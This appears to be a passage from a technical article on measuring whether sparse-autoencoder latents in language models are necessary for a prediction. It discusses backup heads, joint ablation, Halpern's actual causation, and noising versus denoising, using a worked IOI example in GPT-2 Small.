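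To remove a later latent, the researcher has to re-encode the activation during the ablated forward pass and subtract the latent's current value. Subtracting its value from the clean pass would remove too little of a backup that has become more active. It would also remove too much of a latent that has lost its input, pushing the residual stream in the direction opposite to that latent's.

The joint ablation also measures how much of the compensation the group explains. In the running example, later attention and MLPs restore 0.40 logits. If Head A accounts for only 0.17 of that, the other 0.23 must come from elsewhere. For latents, some of the remainder may be in the error term, which a search over the dictionary cannot find.

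### How many forward passes it takes

Scoring n candidates takes 2n + 1 forward passes over the prompts, not counting the clean pass. That was 283 passes for the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small. Scoring all 425,984 latents in the 26-layer set of dictionaries mentioned earlier would take about 852,000 passes for a single target. Testing every pair would take far more, since a single dictionary of 16,000 latents has about 128 million pairs.

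Sparsity avoids most of this computation. A latent that is inactive both before and after the target's removal has a score of exactly zero. With about 100 active latents per layer and 13 later layers, roughly 1,300 candidates remain on a given token, and testing a shortlist of 50 takes 101 passes. A latent that becomes active only after the target's removal needs one pass instead of two, because removing it from the intact model does nothing. The intact-model results can be reused, so testing the same 50 candidates against a second target takes 51 more passes.

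Gradients require even less computation. The IOI researchers multiplied each head's activation by its gradient, with and without the name movers, and ranked heads by the difference. This reached an AUC of 0.911 with two forward and two backward passes, regardless of the number of candidates. The method relies on a local approximation, so for latents it would be more useful for shortlisting candidates than for the final test.

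### When a joint ablation breaks the model

Removing many latents at once can cause damage unrelated to backups. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in which removing 50 latents together from Qwen-2.5-7B produced numbers too large for the 16-bit format in use, so the researchers had to repeat the run in a format with a wider range.

Damage can also depend more on the total size of the edit than on which latents it involves. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes suppressing three latents in pairs by pushing the activation strongly against their directions. On a prompt about how an engine works, suppressing any pair broke the generated text, but so did suppressing any one of the three at twice the strength. The damage can therefore be explained without assuming that the latents were backing each other up. Steering pushes like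 these can be much larger than an ablation, but a joint ablation that removes several large vectors could cause the same problem.

The group of components whose removal does the most damage may not be the group of backups. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, removing the name movers and the eight known backups left GPT-2 Small correct on 71.4% of IOI prompts. Removing the name movers and eight other heads, none of them a known backup, left it correct on only 18.0%. A gradient method had selected those eight heads in the intact model. Removing this second group also disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text about five times as much. Running the same joint ablation on text where the target latent never fires would reveal such general damage.

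## What a necessity test can establish

Researchers use the word "necessary" for different findings about latents. Cho and colleagues use it for their comparison of single-word latents with matched controls, which doesn't show that a prediction needs any particular latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* similarly states that its joint ablations don't imply that each latent in a set is individually necessary. Balcells and colleagues use "necessity" for the share of a later latent's firings on which an earlier latent also fired, a measure that involves no ablation. Two latents can score 0.999 on this measure because both respond to the same word, even if removing the first would leave the second unchanged.

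### The but-for test

Under the standard test of necessity, which comes from the law, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. For a latent, the test is whether the output would have been different without it, and the total effect T measures how different.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses two well-known cases where the test fails. In the first, which philosophers call overdetermination, lightning strikes a dry forest while an arsonist drops a lit match, and either is enough to start the fire. Removing either one alone would not have prevented the fire, so neither passes the test. In the second, called preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the test even though it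 broke the bottle.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that ablation studies inherit both problems, preemption and overdetermination. The paper classes backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, because the first component produces the effect and thereby prevents the second from producing it. The pair of latents that each suffice to trigger the same MLP would be a case of overdetermination, since both feed the MLP in the intact model. *Representation in large language models* (2025) concludes more generally that unchanged behaviour after an intervention may not show that a component had no role.

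Mueller says a simple ablation will still find the preempting component and miss only its backup. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the lost effect. If it made up for all of it, the ablation would miss the first component too, just as removing Suzy's throw changes nothing when Billy's rock would break the bottle anyway.

Overdetermination is harder to search for than preemption because there may be no known component to start from. With preemption, a researcher can remove a known component and see what takes over. It is unclear how often overdetermination happens. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that causes pushing in the same direction usually add up, so each has its own measurable effect. A more likely case is saturation, in which two neurons each push a third close to its maximum activation,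 so removing either one barely lowers that activation.

Mueller argues that these puzzles remain even though effects in a neural network come in degrees, because researchers usually keep only the components with effects above a cutoff. This brings back a yes-or-no judgement. With a cutoff of 0.2, the latent in the running example, whose T is −0.168, would drop out of the analysis.

The but-for test can also fail along a chain of causes. Mueller borrows an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would have survived without the boulder. Similarly, an output can depend on a later latent, and that latent on an earlier one, without the output depending on the earlier one.

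Mueller found a similar case in Pythia-70M. An earlier study had traced how the model continues numbered lists, selecting latents by their effect on the final prediction. The resulting circuit included a layer 3 latent that promotes the next item in a sequence, but it showed no inputs to that latent. When Mueller looked for latents that affect this latent's activation instead, a chain appeared, running from latents for particular numbers to latents for number sequences and then to latents for increasing sequences. A latent can therefore fail a necessity test for the next token but pass one for a later latent.

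### Holding the backup at its actual value

Halpern's definition of an actual cause deals with preemption by adding a second step to the but-for test. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that holding them at the values they actually had and changing the event would remove the outcome.
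3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

In the bottle example, Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle because Suzy's had already broken it. If we hold fixed that Billy's rock doesn't hit, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws.

The forest fire example gives a different result. In a model with only the lightning, the match and the fire, the lightning and the match are jointly the cause, and each is "part of a cause". Similarly, if a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2, no single vote made the difference, and eight voters would have had to switch to change the result. A latent that is one of many contributing a little to a confident prediction is like one of those voters. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*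 (2026) uses Halpern's definition of a cause but also describes later definitions, under which a cause is a necessary member of some set that suffices for the outcome. Under those definitions, the lightning would be a cause in its own right.

McGrath and colleagues suggested using actual causation to decide whether the layer that acted in the intact network or the components that compensate after ablation are responsible for an output. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses Halpern's definition of actual causation to explain network predictions. Nobody appears to have applied this definition to self-repair after removing a single latent, but the running example shows how it would work.

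Suppose the latent promotes "Mary", whose clean logit is 12.0, and "John" has a logit of 11.5 that doesn't depend on the latent. These figures use the clean normalization scale, since rescaling can't change which name is ahead.

| Intervention | Logit of "Mary" | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | Mary |
| Remove the latent | 11.60 | Mary |
| Remove the latent, hold Head A at its clean output | 11.43 | John |
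| Remove the latent, hold everything later at its clean output | 11.20 | John |
| Remove Head A only | 11.95 | Mary |

The latent fails the but-for test for the answer "Mary", but it is still an actual cause because ablating it changes the answer when Head A, the backup, can't respond. Head A is in Billy's position because it contributes only 0.05 in the intact model, and holding other components at their clean values doesn't make the answer depend on it.

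To reach this verdict, a researcher needs a record of what Head A did in the clean pass. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) explains that distinguishing a preempting cause from a preempted one requires a variable whose value depends on which of them produced the effect. A model with variables for only the two throws and the bottle can't distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. A researcher who records only the ablated latent and the final logit has the same problem. Finding the right variables to hold fixed is a separate difficulty. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) finds them automatically in the bottle example, but that model has only a few yes-or-no variables.

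*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) objects that the definition relies on a strange situation. In the standard model of the story, Billy never misses, so a world in which Suzy doesn't throw and Billy misses anyway is very far from the actual one. Freezing Head A raises the same objection. The head receives a residual stream without the latent but writes as if the latent were there, which no text would make it do. The resulting −0.57 helps show what each component contributed, but it doesn't predict how the model will behave.

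Halpern acknowledges another difficulty. A bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If the poison is held fixed, the victim would have died without the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern responds by bringing in judgements about which situations are normal.

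A latent and a later neuron that erases it have the same structure as the antidote and the poison. Freezing MLP X increases the effect of removing the latent from 0.40 to 0.70, but the extra 0.30 only offsets suppression that the latent itself caused. Freezing Head A, the component that took over, and letting the suppressors weaken gives 0.57, which is a better measure of the latent's contribution to the intact model. Freezing everything gives 0.80, which measures only what the latent wrote.

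### Four claims about a latent

A statement that a latent is necessary or important could mean any of four things, and each has its own measurement.

| Claim | Measurement | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| The latent contributed to the logit in the intact pass | D | 0.80 |
| The logit depends on the latent when the model can respond | T | −0.168 |
| The logit depends on the latent when its backup can't respond | Ablation with the backup frozen or removed | −0.57 at the clean scale |
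| The latent is enough to restore the output | Adding the latent on a prompt where it is silent | +0.70 of a missing 8.0 |

D covers only what the latent adds directly. An early latent may also contribute through later layers, in which case the researcher has to examine those routes. One way is path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as letting a change reach only one chosen later component. Here, the researcher subtracts the latent's vector from that component's input and leaves everything else in the model as it was.

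For the third claim, freezing a backup and removing it are different experiments. Freezing keeps the backup at its clean value, as Halpern's 2015 definition requires. Removing it sets it to a value it didn't have, which earlier versions of the definition allowed. With A for the latent and B for the backups, the effect of the latent once the backups are gone is

J = T(A, B) − T(B)

For the latent and Head A, J is −0.62 + 0.05 = −0.57 at the clean scale. Freezing gives the same number only because nothing else in this example responds to Head A. In the earlier case of two latents that can each trigger an MLP alone, freezing the second latent would reveal nothing because it was already active, so the researcher has to remove it.

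Testing the fourth claim requires a comparison prompt. Suppose that on a similar prompt with other names, the latent is inactive and "Mary" has a logit of 4.0. Adding the latent's clean vector f d raises this to 4.7. This is only 0.7 of the missing 8.0, so the latent contributes to the prediction but isn't sufficient for it.

Heimersheim and Nanda call this second kind of experiment denoising, because it puts a value from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted one. Noising puts a value from the corrupted prompt into the clean run. In their terms, noising tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it, and neither result implies the other. If the behaviour needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising either one alone doesn't restore it. If A or B is enough, denoising either one restores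 the behaviour, but noising either one alone doesn't break it.

Components late in the model pass a sufficiency test more easily. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head brings "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron combines the two words. Restoring only the neuron's output restores the prediction, because that output already includes everything the head and the word embeddings supplied. A late latent that represents the answer could pass the same test, but that wouldn't show where the model computed the answer.

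### The interaction hidden in a noising score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, work out exactly how noising and denoising differ. Write Y(a) for the output on the clean prompt a, and Y(a′) for the output on the corrupted prompt a′. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output of the clean run with component M set to its corrupted value, and Y(a′, M(a)) is the reverse. Then

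denoising = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

noising = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))

noising = denoising + interaction

The denoising effect is called the pure indirect effect. The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. If a latent is inactive on the corrupted prompt, noising it is the same as setting it to zero, so its noising effect is −T, which is 0.168 in the running example. Subtracting the denoising effect of 0.70 gives an interaction of −0.532.

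Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show that the interaction vanishes if later layers respond linearly over the range between the two prompts. Otherwise its size is limited by how far the component's output moves between the prompts, how far the rest of the stream moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. A small latent therefore has a small interaction, but the ratio of interaction to effect needn't be small. Let g be the gradient of the logit at the latent's layer on the clean prompt and g′ the gradient on the corrupted one. For a latent that is silent on the corrupted prompt and makes only a small edit,

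noising ≈ f (g · d)

denoising ≈ f (g′ · d)

interaction ≈ f (g − g′) · d

All three shrink together as f shrinks. What matters is how differently the later layers treat the decoder direction in the two contexts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied attention heads and MLPs, not latents. They ranked every attention head in a model by its noising score and by its denoising score, then computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. On subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used entirely new names. With new names, the correlation in GPT-2 Medium was 0.15. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, it was 0.513 in GPT-2 Small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

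The rankings differ for these heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, which are named by layer and head number. Effects are in units of the logit difference, and ranks are out of 144.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
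| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | Steers name movers off the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |

Testing necessity by noising makes the second name mover look harmful. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers rank between 4th and 12th by denoising, but between 15th and 128th by noising. This is a typical case of a necessity test missing components that can perform the task.

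Dropping the interaction and ranking by denoising creates the opposite problem. Nine heads in the circuit detect the repeated name or pass on where it occurred. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, but denoising ranks only one of them that high. These heads depend on others in the circuit. When one is restored in a run where no name repeats, it has no repetition to detect or pass on, and the heads that would use its output lack the rest of their input.

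Denoising scores don't measure what a head does in the intact model, either. The corrupted prompts replace every name, so when patching in a name mover's clean output adds "Mary" to the residual stream, "Mary" appears nowhere in the prompt. Copy suppression requires the word to appear earlier in the prompt, so the suppressing heads probably can't counteract the name mover, which may partly explain why the name movers' denoising scores are so large.

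A negative interaction does not identify a backup either. If the four suppressed heads were backups for the name movers, their effect should grow when the name movers are ablated. For three of the four, ablating the name movers changed their effect by at most about 0.02, so their low noising scores must have some other cause. A different backup, head 10.2, had an interaction of only −0.07, but its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were ablated. Finding backups therefore still requires a joint ablation, and conditional co-ablation is one way to choose what to ablate.

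Using nearly identical prompts makes the two scores agree but doesn't solve the problem. With the two names swapped, the noising ranking would leave all four heads of the induction group, including head 5.5, out of the top 26. Tests on artificial models offer little protection either. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 transformers whose weights a compiler had written from simple programs, and 99 of them had essentially no interaction for any component. A method could perform well on such models without being tested on interactions.

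Latents may be affected less than heads, since Ma, Mei and Sala found that the effects of removing several latents from one late layer are mostly additive. But they removed latents from runs on a single prompt, whereas this interaction also depends on everything else that changes between two prompts. Nobody seems to have measured this interaction for single latents.

### Predicting a deletion and explaining the intact model

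T is the right quantity for someone who plans to delete a latent. The edited model's backups and normalization will still respond to the deletion, so D would overstate the damage. But a permanent edit removes the latent at every position and on every kind of text, so measuring T at one token isn't enough.

Separate values of T also don't predict the effect of ablating several components together. On the task with years in GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the second MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 0.374 and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, about a quarter more than the sum. Ablating more components can also have a smaller effect. In the IOI task, ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help the model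 when the circuit is intact and push it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

T is the wrong quantity for describing what the intact model computed. Two models could have identical activations on a prompt even though one contains a backup that stays inactive unless the latent is missing. D would be the same in both, but T would differ solely because of the backup, which played no part in the intact pass. McGrath and colleagues make a related point about automated searches that choose components by their total effects, since those effects don't fully reflect the structure of the intact network.

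However, D counts the 0.80 that the latent writes and ignores the suppression it causes, so it isn't a full account of the intact computation. A mechanism also arguably includes its safeguards, just as a description of an aircraft's hydraulics would be incomplete without the reserve system. Rushing and Nanda ask whether a component with a large direct effect and complete self-repair is irrelevant, or important but compensated for. The four claims make this less of a dilemma. The component contributed, but the output doesn't depend on it as long as the model can respond to its removal.

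Rushing and Nanda reply that, in practice, the few most important components still stand out after partial repair. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, because the 30% that a backup typically fails to restore is still fairly large.

The argument is strongest when later layers restore the same share of every contribution. If they restored 70% of each, every effect would shrink to 0.3 of its size and the order wouldn't change. If repair ranges from nothing to 70%, a component is certain to stay ahead of another only if its direct contribution is more than 3.3 times as large. If repair can be complete, even a much larger direct contribution doesn't guarantee a higher rank. Head 9.6 fell from second place to 142nd, which shows how far a ranking can move, although that comparison is between denoising and noising rather than between D and T. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair may be lossless or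 excessive on narrow sets of prompts, and IOI prompts are a very narrow set.

The effects of different latents must often differ by no more than a factor of 3.3. The argument also applies only to the ranking of latents. A paper that calls a latent unnecessary because T was 0.02 makes a claim about that latent's absolute effect, which isn't supported by showing that the top of the ranking would have been the same.

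### Reading D, T and J together

The table below shows which conclusions each combination of results supports. "Large" means clearly larger in absolute value than for matched control latents, and B is the group of suspected backups.

| D | T | J | Conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Large | The latent contributed, and the logit depends on it | How much later layers repaired |
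| Large | Small | Large | The latent contributed, and B hid much of the loss | Whether B took over or stopped opposing the latent |
| Large | Small | Small | The latent contributed, and something offsets the loss even without B | Other components, normalization |
| Large | Large | Small | The latent contributed, and its total effect depends on B | Whether removing B broke the model |
| Small | Large | Large | The logit depends on the latent through later layers | Which layers |
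| Small | Large | Small | The latent works mainly through B | Whether B is a next step rather than a backup |
| Small | Small | Large | The latent matters once B is gone | Whether both were at work in the intact model |
| Small | Small | Small | No evidence that this output used the latent | Missed partners, other tokens, other text |

Only the last row comes close to showing that the latent is unused, and the first thing to rule out is that it never fired, as was true of some latents Bal tested.

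If the latent does fire, denoising is a useful further check before calling it unused. Suppose either of two latents is enough to raise the logit, and the researcher tests one without having found the other. J would then be zero because B was the wrong group. But adding the tested latent on a prompt where neither is active would raise the logit by the full amount, even if the researcher doesn't know its partner. Mueller recommends in general both ablating a component where it is active and injecting it where it isn't. Injection won't detect latents that need a partner, since injecting one of those alone does nothing.

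A small T also has to be distinguished from an imprecisely measured one. If the uncertainty on an average T is 0.3 logits, a result near zero can't rule out an effect of 0.2. Results should include the spread across tokens as well as the mean, because effects of opposite sign can cancel in the mean.

A paper that claims necessity for a latent, or the lack of it, should state:

- the token whose logit it measures, the positions ablated, and how often the latent was active there;
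- the replacement value, and whether the error term stayed in place;
- D and T in logits for the same tokens, with T given both for a free and for a frozen final scale;
- which components were frozen or removed as backups, how they were chosen, and on which prompts;
- the comparison prompts for any denoising result, since the answer can change with them;
- the same measurements for matched control latents;
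- which of the four claims the results are meant to support.

A short statement for the running example could say that the latent directly added 0.80 to the logit of "Mary". Removing it at the final position lowered that logit by 0.168, or by 0.40 with the final scale held fixed, and the model still answered "Mary". With Head A already removed, removing the latent lowered the logit by 0.57, enough to change the answer to "John". On a prompt with other names, adding the latent raised the logit of "Mary" by 0.70 out of a missing 8.0. These results place the latent in the second row of the table. They support the first and third claims, only weakly support the second, and count against the fourth.
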